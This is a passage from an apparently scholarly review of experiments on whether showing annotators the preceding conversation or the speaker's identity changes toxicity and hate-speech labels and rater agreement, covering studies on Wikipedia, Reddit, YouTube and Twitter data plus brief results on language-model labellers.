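About six in ten of the changed labels involve counter-hate, whose share almost doubled. This is partly because a comment counts as counter-hate only if it opposes hate in another comment, and raters without the parent comment could not see whether there was any. If the other two labels are merged into "not hate", about 21% of comments changed label. Context moved 12% of all comments into the hate category and 9% out of it, so hate's share rose by only about three points.

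Later work has not always compared labels given with and without context. For *Assessing the Impact of Contextual Information in Hate Speech Detection* (2023), Pérez, Luque and colleagues collected 56,869 Spanish replies to tweets from Argentine news outlets during the COVID-19 pandemic. Every rater could see the outlet's tweet and the linked article, and they labelled 8,715 of the replies hateful. The researchers acknowledge as a limitation that nobody labelled the replies without context, so the study can't show whether context changed the labels.

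A classifier from that period predicted the labels better when it received the outlet's tweet along with the reply, which is indirect evidence that the headline mattered. The gain was about four points out of 100 for hate speech in general, but 17 for hatred of criminals and 12 for hatred of LGBTI people. Adding the whole article helped less than adding the tweet alone. These gains suggest that some replies are hard to interpret without knowing the news story, though a classifier without the headline may go wrong where a person would guess correctly.

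### Why the shifts point in different directions

Context can lead raters to withdraw an offensive label or to give one to a comment that seemed harmless. The studies look less contradictory if these two kinds of change are separated.

In all three studies, context led raters to drop a substantial share of their offensive labels. On Wikipedia, raters without context called 11 comments toxic, and raters with context withdrew that label from four of them (36%) and added it to nine of the other 239 (4%). On Reddit, raters with context withdrew the hate label from 36% of the comments that had it and added it to 16% of the others. On Twitter, they withdrew at least 46% of the abusive labels. Part of each withdrawal rate is noise, because the rarer label is usually less likely to be chosen again in a second vote. The Wikipedia rate is also based on only 11 comments.

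Whether context raises or lowers the total number of offensive labels therefore depends heavily on how many texts readers label offensive without it. In a random sample of Wikipedia comments, there are so few of these labels that a small rate of additions outweighs the withdrawals, and the total rises. In a collection with many sweary tweets, readers have far more labels to withdraw, and the total falls. The same readers could produce both results while using context in the same way.

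How researchers select comments also affects how labels change. Yu and colleagues deliberately included replies to comments that contained hateful terms, which makes context more likely to change a label from neutral to offensive. A short reply with no offensive words may well agree with the hateful comment above it, as when "A brick is more effective" answers someone who wants to hit a woman in the face with a chair.

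Raters who see a message alone probably make different mistakes on Twitter than on Wikipedia. They may well read swearing as hostile and polite wording as friendly. Friends on Twitter often swear at each other without meaning harm, so context there tends to show that the swearing was harmless. Wikipedia has rules on civility, and an editor who wants to belittle another may prefer sarcasm to swearing, so context there may more often show that polite wording was hostile. No one has tested this explanation directly. A test would require raters to label comments from both platforms under the same instructions.

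The amount of context shown to raters only partly explains how labels change. Xenos and colleagues showed raters only the parent comment, and Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed the parent comment and a discussion title, yet their results went in opposite directions. On Twitter, showing raters just one earlier tweet reduced abusive labels by 42%.

The effect of showing context may also depend on whether the parent comment is toxic. In 2026, Yue and Vance returned to the posts of Xenos and colleagues and calculated how many times more often raters call a reply toxic when its parent is toxic than when its parent is civil. The ratio was 2.48 for raters who saw only the reply and 3.36 for those who saw both comments. With context, toxic labels on replies to civil comments therefore became about a quarter less common relative to those on replies to toxic comments. A civil parent may reassure raters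 that a rough-sounding reply is harmless, but the two sets of votes came from different projects, which could also explain the difference.

Yue and Vance found the opposite pattern in large language models that labelled the same posts. When the models saw the parent comment, the ratio fell from 1.46 to 1.24 for Anthropic's Haiku, from 1.67 to 1.28 for Google's Gemma and from 1.70 to 0.98 for Alibaba's Qwen. In a wider set of Civil Comments posts, Qwen flagged 27% of the toxic replies to civil comments but only 17% of the toxic replies to toxic ones. The models appear to compare a reply with the comment above it, so an insult looks milder next to another insult. Adding the conversation to a model's instructions therefore may not move its labels towards those of people who have read the same conversation.

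The original counts are a safer basis for comparing these studies than later summaries, which can be wrong. Xenos and colleagues describe the drop in toxicity ratings on news sites as consistent with the 2020 Wikipedia study, although the Wikipedia raters found more toxicity in context. Four of the Xenos team had worked on the Wikipedia study. Menini and colleagues correctly describe the Wikipedia result as the opposite of their own.

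### How common context-sensitive comments are

Both random samples suggest that about one comment in 20 gets a different yes-or-no label when raters see the parent comment. Context probably causes fewer changes than that, because some labels would have changed anyway. Complete reversals, in which everyone objects to a comment alone and nobody does in context, are rarer still. But both studies showed raters little more than one earlier comment, and information about the speakers or the rest of the thread might have changed more labels.

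In 2020, Pavlopoulos and colleagues found no reliable benefit from giving classifiers the parent comment, and suggested that their data contained too few comments for which it mattered. Comments whose labels change with context are expensive to collect because they are rare. A random sample of 1,000 comments would contain about 50, and a researcher would have to pay for labels on all 1,000 to find them.

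Xenos and colleagues tried to find such comments automatically, a task they call context-sensitivity estimation. For each post, they took the share of raters who called it toxic without context and subtracted the share who did so with context. A positive difference means context made raters more lenient. They trained a version of BERT to predict this difference from the text, then used it to select 250 posts from about two million. New raters labelled these posts in context, along with 250 chosen at random.

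By the researchers' criterion, 99 of the selected posts (39.6%) were context-sensitive, compared with 43 of the random ones (17.2%). The rate for random posts is much higher than one in 20 because the criterion is lenient. A post counts if the difference between its scores with and without context exceeds the sum of their standard errors. For example, if none of the five raters with context objects to a post, two objections from the ten raters without context are enough, and a difference of that size can easily arise by chance.

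The selection may also favour posts that divide raters for other reasons, since scores for divisive posts vary more between groups. However, raters more often reported that the parent comment helped them with the selected posts than with the random ones. These reports don't depend on comparing two scores, so they are better evidence that the method found posts where context matters.

The model made its predictions from the target comment alone, and simple attempts to add the parent comment did not improve them. The researchers suggest that a reply such as "NO!!" shows by itself that its meaning depends on context. The model may also have learned to detect certain topics. Four of the six selected posts that the researchers print are about gay people or same-sex relationships. In one, the writer asks whether a judge is gay and says they don't understand the comment they are answering. Five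 in six raters called this post toxic when it was shown alone, compared with one in five when it was shown in context. If the model mostly finds posts that mention particular groups, a dataset built with it would show how context affects those posts but could miss sarcasm or jokes on other subjects.

Context-sensitive comments are therefore rare in ordinary discussion and much more common in datasets that focus on hostile exchanges. Someone measuring the average toxicity of a news site can probably ignore context for most posts, but a moderator reviewing reported comments is likely to see many that they would judge differently after reading the earlier conversation.

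The share of comments for which context matters also limits what an experiment can show about disagreement. If context matters for only 5% of the comments in a random sample, removing every disagreement about those comments would lower average pairwise disagreement by at most about 2.5 percentage points, because with two labels, no more than about half of the pairs of raters can disagree about a comment.

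## Experiments that show raters the preceding conversation: whether agreement rises

Raters agree slightly more often when they can see the conversation, according to the most direct test so far. In *Quantifying the impact of context* (Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak, 2022), ten people labeled 10,759 YouTube comments, once inside their threads and once in isolation. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.035 higher with context. Earlier experiments on Wikipedia, Twitter, Reddit and news comments offer much weaker evidence about agreement, because the researchers mainly studied how context changes the labels.

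### Ten raters and 10,759 comments

The comments came from 100 discussion threads under videos about COVID-19. The raters were master's students at the University of Ljubljana, and each had already labelled about 20,000 English comments in earlier projects, plus 32,000 in Slovenian and Croatian. They chose from four labels: "acceptable", "inappropriate" (obscene or vulgar), "offensive" (contempt, dehumanization or offensive generalization) and "violent" (inciting physical violence).

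In the first round, the students labelled whole threads. Two weeks later, they labelled single comments from many threads in random order. The comments, raters and instructions were the same in both rounds. Two people labelled each comment in each round, and nobody labelled the same comment twice, so no one could repeat a remembered answer. Ljubešić and colleagues ran the round with context first so that any benefit from practice would favour the round without context.

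The rounds also differed in that, with context, both raters of a comment read the same thread in the same order, and they may have settled into a similar standard for that thread. Some of the gain in agreement could come from this shared sequence rather than from information in the thread.

The researchers calculated an alpha for each rater against the others, treating the four labels as an ordered scale.

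| Alpha | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|
| All comments, median of the ten raters | 0.582 | 0.617 |
| All comments, lowest and highest rater | 0.407 and 0.633 | 0.507 and 0.708 |
| Top-level comments, median | 0.607 | 0.617 |
| Replies, median | 0.548 | 0.600 |

Eight of the ten raters agreed more with their colleagues when they had context, and the other two agreed only slightly less. If context made no difference, a result this lopsided would occur about 1.4% of the time (p = 0.014). That figure is probably too low, because the test treats the ten scores as independent, but each disagreement lowers two raters' scores. The gain from context was also small compared with the differences between raters. In each round, the highest and lowest agreement scores differed by about 0.2, roughly six times that gain.

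Agreement rose by 5.2 points for replies and 1.0 point for top-level comments, as one would expect if replies depend more on earlier messages. Eight of ten raters improved on replies (p = 0.014) and seven on top-level comments (p = 0.084). The researchers tested each gain separately but did not test whether one was larger than the other, so the difference between the gains is less certain than the two p-values suggest.

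Raters also agreed less on replies in both rounds. Replies averaged 177 characters, compared with 147 for non-replies, which contradicted Ljubešić and colleagues' initial suspicion that replies were shorter and so gave raters less to go on. They now think that replies depend so heavily on earlier messages that they remain hard to judge even for someone who has read the thread.

### How much disagreement went away

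Alpha rose partly because it corrects for chance agreement, and raters used the rarer labels more often when they had context. They gave 28.4% of comments a label other than "acceptable" with context, compared with 25.9% without it.

By a rough calculation, the extra objections alone would account for two-thirds of the gain in alpha. Nearly 99% of the labels were either "acceptable" or "offensive", so the task was close to a choice between two labels. If the median alphas hold for the whole group, raters disagreed about 16.0% of the time without context and 15.6% with it. If the disagreement rate had stayed at 16.0%, the extra objections would still have raised alpha from 0.582 to about 0.606.

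Raters did agree more about which comments were objectionable, though. On the same assumptions, when one rater objected to a comment, the chance that the other also objected rose from about 69% to 73%, which helps anyone who acts on a single person's label. But missing context explained very little of the disagreement in this experiment, about 3% of the raw disagreement, or 8% as measured by alpha.

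The shift towards harsher labels matches the result of the 2020 Wikipedia study. Ljubešić and colleagues write that the news-site study by Xenos and colleagues also found more toxicity when raters saw the context, but that study found less.

Context made the largest relative difference to calls for violence. The researchers compared each label a comment received in context with each label it received alone, which gives four comparisons per comment. In 62 comparisons, the label was "violent" in context and "acceptable" without it, and in 23 the reverse was true. The 62 could therefore come from as few as 16 comments.

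One such comment is "Good time to disinfect the room with a bomb", posted under a video of the US president meeting members of Congress. The two raters who saw the thread both chose "violent", and the two who saw the comment alone both chose "acceptable". These labels are at opposite ends of the scale, but agreement was perfect in both conditions.

Agreement did change for the comment "Take your country back my fellow citizens!" It appeared on a right-wing populist channel, under a video about job losses during the pandemic, in a thread that the researchers describe as loaded and aggressive. Without the thread, one rater chose "violent" and the other "acceptable", but both chose "violent" when shown the thread. The comment could fit either an election rally or a riot, and the thread apparently led both raters to the same guess.

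Two raters disagreed in both rounds about a comment that blamed "the deep state" and added, "They need to be purged". Without context, one chose "acceptable" and the other "offensive"; with context, one chose "offensive" and the other "violent". The comment was a reply to a video about the killing of a coronavirus researcher, on a channel known for disinformation. Knowing this may have made the comment look more sinister, but it doesn't clarify whether "purged" means dismissed or killed. The raters may have understood the word differently, or they may have agreed that it was a threat of some kind but disagreed about what counts as "violent".

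### Agreement in the earlier experiments

The only other pair of figures comes from Pavlopoulos and colleagues, who found an alpha of 0.72 without context and 0.70 with it for 123 Wikipedia texts. These texts belong to the larger of their two collections, where toxicity was so rare that a random sample of 123 would include one or two toxic comments.

Alpha is unstable when raters call so few texts toxic. Suppose three raters label 123 texts. All three call one text toxic, two call a second text toxic, and nobody calls the rest toxic. Alpha is then 0.80. If one rater calls one more text toxic, alpha falls to 0.66. A difference of 0.02 is therefore not evidence that context lowers agreement, nor is it evidence against the YouTube result.

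Menini et al. and Xenos et al. report agreement only for raters who saw the earlier messages (85.6% and 92%, respectively). These figures show roughly how much disagreement remains when raters have context, but without matching figures for the comments shown alone, we can't tell whether context reduced it.

Agreement in the news-site study was high largely because most posts were harmless and every rater recognised this. The published dataset includes both sets of scores, so other researchers could calculate the missing figure, although they would be comparing raters from two different projects.

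Yu and colleagues set the alpha of 0.6 in their Reddit study as a target in advance. They collected five votes per comment and estimated each rater's competence with a statistical model called MACE. Then they discarded all the votes of the lowest-ranked rater, recalculated alpha and repeated the process until it reached 0.6. The final alpha therefore can't show whether raters who saw the parent comment agreed more than those who didn't, because filtering would bring both groups to the same level however much they had disagreed at first. Comparing them would require each group's alpha before filtering, or the number of votes it took each group to reach the target.

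Filtering of this kind removes careless raters, but it could also remove careful raters whose unusual standards make them look incompetent. If so, the researchers removed some normative disagreement along with the mistakes.

### Raters from inside and outside the targeted group

The Ljubljana students were similar in age, education and nationality. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) studied people who might be expected to differ. They took 2,520 statements about eight groups from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written text about minorities, and recruited 828 raters in the United States. Six raters scored each statement from 1 to 5 for toxicity to the group it mentioned. Three belonged to that group (in-group raters) and three did not (out-group raters). Scores above 3 counted as toxic.

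In-group and out-group raters gave different labels to 27.5% of posts. Overall, out-group raters were more likely to call a post toxic, especially if it was about women, LGBTQ+ people, Jewish people or Black people. For posts about Asian people, they more often missed harm that in-group raters saw. The two kinds of disagreement were more evenly balanced for posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people.

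Much of the 27.5% may be unrelated to group membership. Individual raters often disagreed, with alphas between 0.30 and 0.47 depending on the group discussed, and three raters are too few to represent a population reliably. If those alphas apply to the toxic or non-toxic label and opinions vary smoothly from post to post, two sets of three raters from the same population would differ on about 18% to 26% of posts. But chance does not explain why out-group raters were harsher about some groups and more lenient about another, since Suvarna and colleagues found that the difference in ratings was statistically significant.

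To add context, the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to write two Reddit discussions around each statement. One prompt called for a hostile, conspiratorial or discriminatory discussion, and the other for a neutral or constructive one, in which somebody might quote the statement as a misconception or ask why people believe it. Each discussion had a title, an opening post, the original statement as a comment and at least one reply to it. In-group raters checked whether the discussions were realistic, and the researchers kept 4,302 of them, about 85%.

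Showing raters a statement alone, in a benign discussion and in a hostile one is close to an ideal test of how context affects disagreement. But raters saw the statements alone before they saw the discussions, so their first answers may have influenced their second. The researchers also combined the hostile and benign discussions when they reported the effect of context, which hides any difference between the two.

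The overall share of toxic posts was 40% with or without a discussion. But within the eight groups, both the labels and the gap between in-group and out-group raters changed.

| Posts about each group, after adding a discussion | In-group and out-group raters disagreed less | In-group and out-group raters disagreed more |
|---|---|---|
| Labels moved towards toxic | Black people | Muslims, women |
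| Labels moved towards non-toxic | Asian people | Jewish people, Latinos, LGBTQ+ people, Mexicans |

Context narrowed the gap between in-group and out-group raters for two groups and widened it for six. The direction of the label shift didn't predict whether the gap would narrow or widen, since every combination occurs in the table. On average, the gap widened because out-group raters missed more of the harm that in-group raters saw. For posts about LGBTQ+ people, however, out-group raters missed less harm and the gap still widened, so they must have objected to more posts that in-group raters considered harmless.

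Some of these changes may be noise, and Suvarna and colleagues report no significance test for them. If the posts are spread evenly, each group has about 315 bare statements and 540 with a discussion, so a change of up to about six percentage points in any one group could easily arise by chance. The results are stronger evidence that context doesn't reliably increase agreement between the two sets of raters than that context reduces it.

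The generated discussions may also have left unclear the most important fact, whether the commenter is endorsing the statement or repeating it for discussion. In one benign example, somebody has heard that all Asians love kung fu movies and asks whether it's true. Next comes the statement to be labelled, "All asians love kung fu movies," and then a reply that calls the films amazing. Raters still have to guess what the commenter meant. The prompts barred GPT-4o from altering the statement, so it could not add the few words that would have made this clear.

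The rating form also asked how toxic a comment was to a particular community. An out-group rater has to guess how members of that community would react, and a Reddit thread may not help with that. If in-group and out-group raters differ because only the in-group raters know this from experience, the missing information is about the comment's readers, and a longer conversation won't necessarily supply it.

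### Similar raters and shared mistakes

Ljubešić and colleagues chose similar raters to keep social and cultural differences out of the comparison. They see no reason to expect very different conclusions with other raters. In the model of guesses and standards, though, context helps people agree when they already share a standard. Students of the same age, nationality and training probably share more standards than two random internet users, so context should remove a smaller share of the disagreement in a mixed group.

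The students' experience could have had the opposite effect. After tens of thousands of comments, they may have learned to make the same guesses about messages without context, which would leave less disagreement for context to remove. They were also reading about American and Canadian politics in a foreign language, so they may have learned things from a video title that local raters would already know. Finding out which of these influences was strongest would require repeating the experiment with other raters.

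The researchers measured label quality by agreement, while acknowledging that agreement captures only part of quality. Two raters can agree and both be wrong. Both students labelled "Take your country back my fellow citizens!" as violent. The aggressive thread may have shown them what the writer meant, or it may equally have led them to blame one commenter for the tone of the others, and agreement would rise in either case.

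Raters can also agree closely because they disregard context. Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen (2024), in *Content Moderation in Online Platforms*, themselves marked the inappropriate words in 39 short Reddit threads before giving the task to crowdworkers. Two of the three followed the instructions strictly and marked such words regardless of context. Their Cohen's kappa, an agreement coefficient for two raters, was 0.805. The third considered whether the words were meant to offend, and had kappas of only 0.587 and 0.573 with the other two.

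Most of that drop may come from the third expert's tendency to mark longer passages, such as "shit comments" where the others marked only the first word. The two strict experts marked exactly the same passage 76% of the time, but the third matched them only about 45% of the time. If any overlap counts as a match, the figures are much closer, at 83% and 77%. With only three people, it's also impossible to separate the effect of considering context from one person's habits. Still, the strict experts agreed so well partly because their rule didn't require them to judge anybody's intentions. A project that selected its method for the highest kappa would choose that rule, even if its purpose was to find comments that hurt people.

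Higher agreement is therefore not good evidence that context helped unless the labels also became more accurate. Researchers could check the accuracy of some labels by asking the writers of the comments what they meant. For a comment like the one about the "deep state", this would establish whether the writer was calling for violence, but not how offensive the comment was.

### Context that nobody reads

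Context can also have a small effect because raters skipped it, as crowdworkers tended to do in early trials of the Wikipedia study. Xenos and colleagues note that the more context researchers include, the harder it is to make sure that raters have considered it.

In the "Shut up, you idiot" example, showing raters the context reduced disagreement by only a quarter as much when half of them skipped it. The reduction in that example is proportional to the square of the share of raters who read the context, because both raters in a pair need the missing fact. If 80% read it, researchers would see 64% of the full effect. If 30% read it, they would see only 9% and might well conclude that context was useless.

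Besides asking a question about the parent comment, as the Wikipedia study did, researchers can slow raters down. In the Reddit study, Yu and colleagues made raters wait before they could reveal the reply and again before they could submit a label. The delays lasted up to a few seconds, depending on the length of the text. The team also blocked raters who completed more than ten tasks at an average of less than five seconds each, which was half the time the task had taken in a pilot. These measures make it harder to rush, but a rater can still look away from the screen while the timer runs.

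Another solution is to show raters less of the conversation. Yu and colleagues showed only the parent comment, partly because earlier research suggested that reading a full conversation could influence raters' own stance. A short context is easier to read, but it may lack the relevant fact. Ljubešić and colleagues examined comments whose labels changed between "acceptable" and "violent" and found that the topic of the video and the tone of the whole thread usually mattered more than the nearest messages, so an experiment that showed only the parent comment would have missed most of these cases.

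Their own design largely avoids the problem. The students had to label every comment in a thread, so most of the context for each comment was text they had just judged. Unread messages are therefore an unlikely explanation for the small gain in agreement. The students may still have missed relevant context, since a person can label a whole thread without watching the video above it.

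## Experiments that tell raters who is speaking

Even a full thread may not show who the people in it are or how well they know each other. Several experiments have told raters the speaker's race, job or relationship to the hearer, and this often changes their ratings. These experiments provide much less evidence about whether the information makes raters agree more, because the researchers mostly compared average ratings.

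### A note about dialect or race

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) collected new ratings for 1,351 tweets from two existing datasets. Some were in African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not unique to them. In the control condition, raters saw a tweet introduced by "A Twitter user tweeted". In the dialect condition, a line under the tweet added "which our AI system thinks is in African American English". In the race condition, the introduction became "A Twitter user that is likely Black/African American tweeted". Raters who saw either note could tick a box if the AI prediction seemed wrong.

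Separate groups of 110, 143 and 81 crowdworkers rated tweets in the control, dialect and race conditions, respectively. About three-quarters of each group were White, and each tweet received five ratings per condition. All the workers answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to two questions: "Does this post seem offensive/disrespectful to you?" and "Could this post be considered offensive/disrespectful to anyone?"

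The table shows the answers for tweets in African American English. The last column, calculated from the other three, is the chance that two answers drawn at random from the same row would differ.

| | Yes | Maybe | No | Two random answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to you: control | 26.9% | 12.5% | 60.6% | 54% |
| Offensive to you: dialect note | 23.2% | 12.8% | 64.0% | 52% |
| Offensive to you: race note | 18.0% | 15.0% | 67.0% | 50% |
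| Offensive to anyone: control | 42.5% | 25.1% | 32.3% | 65% |
| Offensive to anyone: dialect note | 33.1% | 22.7% | 44.1% | 64% |
| Offensive to anyone: race note | 30.1% | 28.4% | 41.4% | 66% |

Either note lowered the average answer to the "anyone" question from 0.55 to 0.44, counting "yes" as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. For the raters' own reactions, the race note lowered the average from 0.33 to 0.25, while the smaller drop with the dialect note was not statistically significant.

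Sap and colleagues did not report agreement by condition, though they could have calculated it from the five ratings per tweet in each condition. Across the whole experiment, pairs of raters agreed 76% of the time on whether a tweet could offend anyone (kappa 0.48) and 74% of the time on whether it offended them (kappa 0.30). The last column of the table doesn't measure agreement by condition, because it mixes disagreement about a single tweet with differences between tweets. It does show that answers to the "anyone" question were about as spread out with the notes as without them. With the race note, "yes" answers fell by 12 points, but about a quarter of that fall went to "maybe", which hardly suggests that raters had become certain.

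### A fact, a hint or a stereotype

The simplest explanation for the shift is that the notes gave raters a fact they were missing. One of the researchers' sample tweets is "I swear I saw his ass yesterday." A reader who doesn't know African American English may find this crude, but its speakers understand "his ass" here as an ordinary way to say "him".

But besides a fact about the writer, the researchers told raters in the dialect and race conditions that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and gave the n-word ending in "-a" and the suffix "-ass" as examples of harmless usage. In the race condition, the sample answers included a post in which a Black writer uses the n-word, marked as not toxic. The task instructions also warned workers that their future tasks might be limited if their responses were "very different from what we're looking for", which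 gave anyone who wanted more work a reason to follow the guidance.

Telling raters that a word is harmless from certain speakers changes the standard they apply as well as what they know. If the notes did increase agreement, some of the increase could have come from raters applying the same rule, as they do under prescriptive guidelines.

The answers to the "anyone" question add to the suspicion. Whether a post could offend literally anyone hardly depends on the writer's race, because somebody may still object. Yet the average for this question fell by 0.11 with the race note, while the average for raters' own reactions fell by 0.08. With the dialect note, the falls were 0.11 and about 0.04. Raters may have taken "anyone" to mean the people likely to read the tweet, in which case the dialect would be useful to know. They may also have realised which answer the researchers expected. Sap and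 colleagues raise the related possibility that people who don't want to seem prejudiced answer differently when they know the writer is Black.

Stereotypes could move ratings in either direction. A rater might excuse a real insult on the assumption that Black people talk that way, or judge ordinary swearing more harshly because a Black person did it. In *Perceptions of profanity* (2014), 134 people from a university in the southern United States were randomly assigned to read about either Black or White customers who swear after a frustrating experience in a shop. They rated the n-word as more offensive from White speakers, but ordinary profanities as more offensive from Black speakers. Swearing aloud in a shop differs from writing a tweet, so the two experiments are only loosely comparable. Still, the result makes it less likely that simply identifying a writer as Black makes people lenient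 about swearing, and more likely that the advice about harmless words mattered.

The same identity can also affect raters differently. *A quantitative and qualitative analysis of social dominance orientation and race-related comments* (2014) describes an experiment with American students. Those who scored high on social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups to rank above others, were more likely to see racism when a Black person made a biased comment about White people. Naming the speaker's race may therefore expose differences in standards that an anonymous comment would hide, as the hostile speaker did in the muppet example. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that telling raters the writer's dialect or race can reinforce their implicit biases instead of suppressing them.

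To separate these explanations, researchers could divide raters into four groups and give them a note about the writer, the advice about harmless words, both or neither. If the advice alone lowered ratings as much as both together, the note would have little effect beyond that of the advice. The tweets should include some whose meaning depends on dialect and some plain insults, such as "You are a moron". A note that only explains the dialect should lower ratings of the first kind but not the second, while general leniency or a wish to please the researchers would lower both. Sap and colleagues report only an average for all the tweets in African American English. They also used whichever identity their software inferred for the writer, so no rater saw the same tweet attributed to a White writer.

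*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) takes a stronger view of the experiment, treating the original abusive labels on such comments as presumably wrong because properly informed raters don't mark them as abusive. The results don't support such a complete reversal. Even with the race note, raters said in 18% of answers that the tweet was offensive to them and in 30% that it could offend someone. A lower average also doesn't establish which ratings were correct, especially when the researchers had told one group what to consider harmless.

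### The same words in different settings

In *COBRA Frames* (2023), Zhou, Zhu and colleagues varied the speaker, the listener and the setting while keeping the words the same. Their leading example, "your English is very good", is a compliment from a teacher to a student learning the language, but it may be an insult from a White man to a non-White colleague, because it implies that non-White people are not native speakers.

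The researchers collected 1,000 statements from a website where people report microaggressions, which are everyday slights that the speaker may not intend. They had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, invent one harmless and one offensive context for each statement, and it produced usable pairs for 982. Three raters then judged each statement in both contexts and chose the context that made it more offensive. For example, "Can you hear me?" is harmless in a phone call, but raters found it offensive when a male manager said it to a female subordinate at an in-person meeting. "That's a good girl" was acceptable from a parent praising a daughter but not from a male boss addressing an employee.

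For their later tests, Zhou and colleagues kept 172 of the 982 statements (about 18%), each in two contexts, which made 344 combinations. All three raters had agreed that each of these statements was offensive in one context and not in the other. The remaining statements may have divided the raters, or GPT-3.5 may have written contexts that didn't change their judgments. Someone who saw only the words and gave each statement the same label both times would get exactly half of the 344 combinations right.

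These results are good evidence that context can reverse a label, but not that context makes raters agree. The final set has perfect agreement because the researchers discarded the items raters disagreed on. Kappa was 0.73 for the full set, but nobody rated the statements without a context, so there is no baseline to compare it with. Raters also saw the two contexts side by side, which made the purpose of the task obvious, and only 109 of 300 candidates had passed the entry test. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this selection probably pushed raters towards one prescribed reading.

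The pairs don't isolate the speaker's identity either. When the speaker changes from a parent to a boss, the listener, the place and the balance of power change too. Workplaces made up 27.5% of the contexts that raters found more offensive and 5.8% of those they found less offensive, while families made up 2.9% of the more offensive contexts and 11.4% of the less offensive ones. But these percentages partly reflect the researchers' own examples, because GPT-3.5 generated the settings after being given them. In one example, the remark about good English was a compliment in a classroom and an insult at work.

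Zhou and colleagues also tested whether people could agree on what a speaker meant. GPT-3.5 had generated likely contexts for statements from ToxiGen, then explanations of the speaker's intent, the group targeted and the probable reactions. Three raters judged 567 of these explanations. At least two found the explanation likely in 97% of cases, and all three did in 84%.

Some speakers' intentions remained in dispute even though raters knew who was speaking, to whom and where. In one case, a White student in a class on Asian culture makes a crude sexual generalisation about Asian mothers to a professor. GPT-3.5 explained the remark as a joke. Only one of the three raters found that likely, and the suggested correction was that the student meant to insult Asian women. So even with a description of the speaker, raters may still have to guess the speaker's intent, which matters most to them.

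### Deans, janitors, friends and strangers

Psychologists have used simpler scenarios to study one feature of the speaker at a time. In *The pragmatics of swearing*, Jay and Janschewitz (2008) asked 121 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to each rate the offensiveness of all 81 combinations of speaker, place and word, from 1 (low) to 7 (high). The speaker was a dean, a student or a janitor, and the place was the dean's office, a dorm room or a parking lot. The nine words ranged from "idiot" and "crap" to some of the strongest swear words in English.

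The effect of the speaker depended on the place. Swearing was generally less appropriate from a dean than from a student, but a dean's swearing was more acceptable in the dean's office than elsewhere on campus. A student's swearing was very inappropriate in the dean's office but fine in a dorm room. A rater who knows only the speaker's job may therefore still need to know the place to choose a label.

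The speaker affected ratings less than the choice of word did. Among native English speakers, average ratings for the dean and the student differed by 1.06 points, while those for the strongest and mildest groups of words differed by 2.74.

The students also varied a good deal in how strict they were, judging roughly by each student's average rating over all 81 situations. Among women who were native speakers, these averages had a standard deviation of 0.88, so if they follow a bell curve, two women picked at random would differ by about one point on average. That is nearly as large as the difference in ratings between a dean and a student as the speaker. Some of the variation may come from how people use a seven-point scale, or from the scenarios leaving out whom the speaker was addressing and why. But every student rated the same combinations of speaker, place and word, so not knowing those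 three facts can't explain the variation.

Experience with English mattered too. Among the 53 non-native speakers, those who became fluent at 12 or later gave an average rating of 4.13, compared with 3.01 for those who became fluent earlier. Jay and Janschewitz suggest that late learners know which words are taboo but are less aware of how the situation can make them less offensive. Telling such raters who is speaking may not help much if they don't know how the speaker affects a word's offensiveness. That could matter on crowdsourcing platforms, where people often label text in a second language.

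The relationship between speaker and hearer can change ratings even when their races stay the same. In two experiments reported in *Out of bounds* (O'Dea, Miller and colleagues, 2015), White observers judged White people's use of the n-word towards Black people. They rated it as less offensive between friends than between strangers, and the form ending in "-a" as less offensive than the one ending in "-er". In the second experiment, ratings also correlated with observers' beliefs about when it is acceptable to express prejudice. Some differences between observers therefore probably reflect their standards rather than missing facts about the relationship.

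ZME Science (2020) reports that the friendship effect appeared again in a later experiment with a Black speaker and a White hearer. Participants rated slurs between friends as less offensive and more affiliative than slurs between strangers. Friendship is probably informative because it makes contempt less likely, but it can also make an insult worse. Jay and Janschewitz cite research from 1996 in which verbally aggressive messages hurt more when they came from friends than from acquaintances. An observer who learns that two people are friends may conclude that no harm was done even though the target feels betrayed.

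Recent studies have paid more attention to the people such remarks target. In *Is It Because I'm Black?* (2025), African American participants reported less negative feeling about a microaggression when the experimenter who delivered it was also African American. *When Using the "N-Word" Goes Wrong* (2026) reports three studies of how Black people perceive speakers of different racial identities who use the word, with 1,063 participants in total. Raters from the targeted group may respond differently to a speaker's stated identity than the mostly White raters in Sap and colleagues' experiment did, so an average from one group can't be assumed to hold for the other.

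### Whether to show raters the speaker's identity

The best argument for showing raters the writer's identity is that they will otherwise guess it. Beyer (2024) cites research showing that listeners assign speakers to social groups from minimal cues, such as the sound of a voice, and that this can activate stereotypes about the group. Readers may well do the same with spelling and slang, in which case withholding the writer's identity doesn't make the labels neutral.

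Wrong guesses can also harm one group more than others. Sap and colleagues found that tweets with more features of African American English were more likely to be labelled "offensive" in one widely used dataset (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in another (0.35). *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) takes the drop in ratings after the dialect note as a sign that part of the problem lies in the labelling rather than the text. The correlations alone are weaker evidence of this, because they depend partly on how each team selected its tweets. Sap and colleagues also assume that tweets in different dialects are equally toxic on average.

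Better labels wouldn't solve the whole problem, because a classifier can add errors of its own. In 2019, a classifier trained on the first of those datasets wrongly flagged 46% of the tweets in African American English that human raters had judged inoffensive, compared with 9% of those in White-aligned English. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) describes a similar disparity among tweets containing the word "b*tch". One classifier was 2.7 times more likely to label such a tweet hate speech if its language resembled that of Black users.

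The most obvious objection to telling raters who is speaking is privacy. A person who posts a joke has not agreed to let strangers see their race, sexuality or religion, and Zhou and colleagues decline on ethical grounds to infer the demographics of real writers. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing speakers or by asking a conditional question about the writer's group, as Arhin and colleagues did. Neither method shows a moderator which group the writer of a particular post belongs to, though the moderator could sometimes ask.

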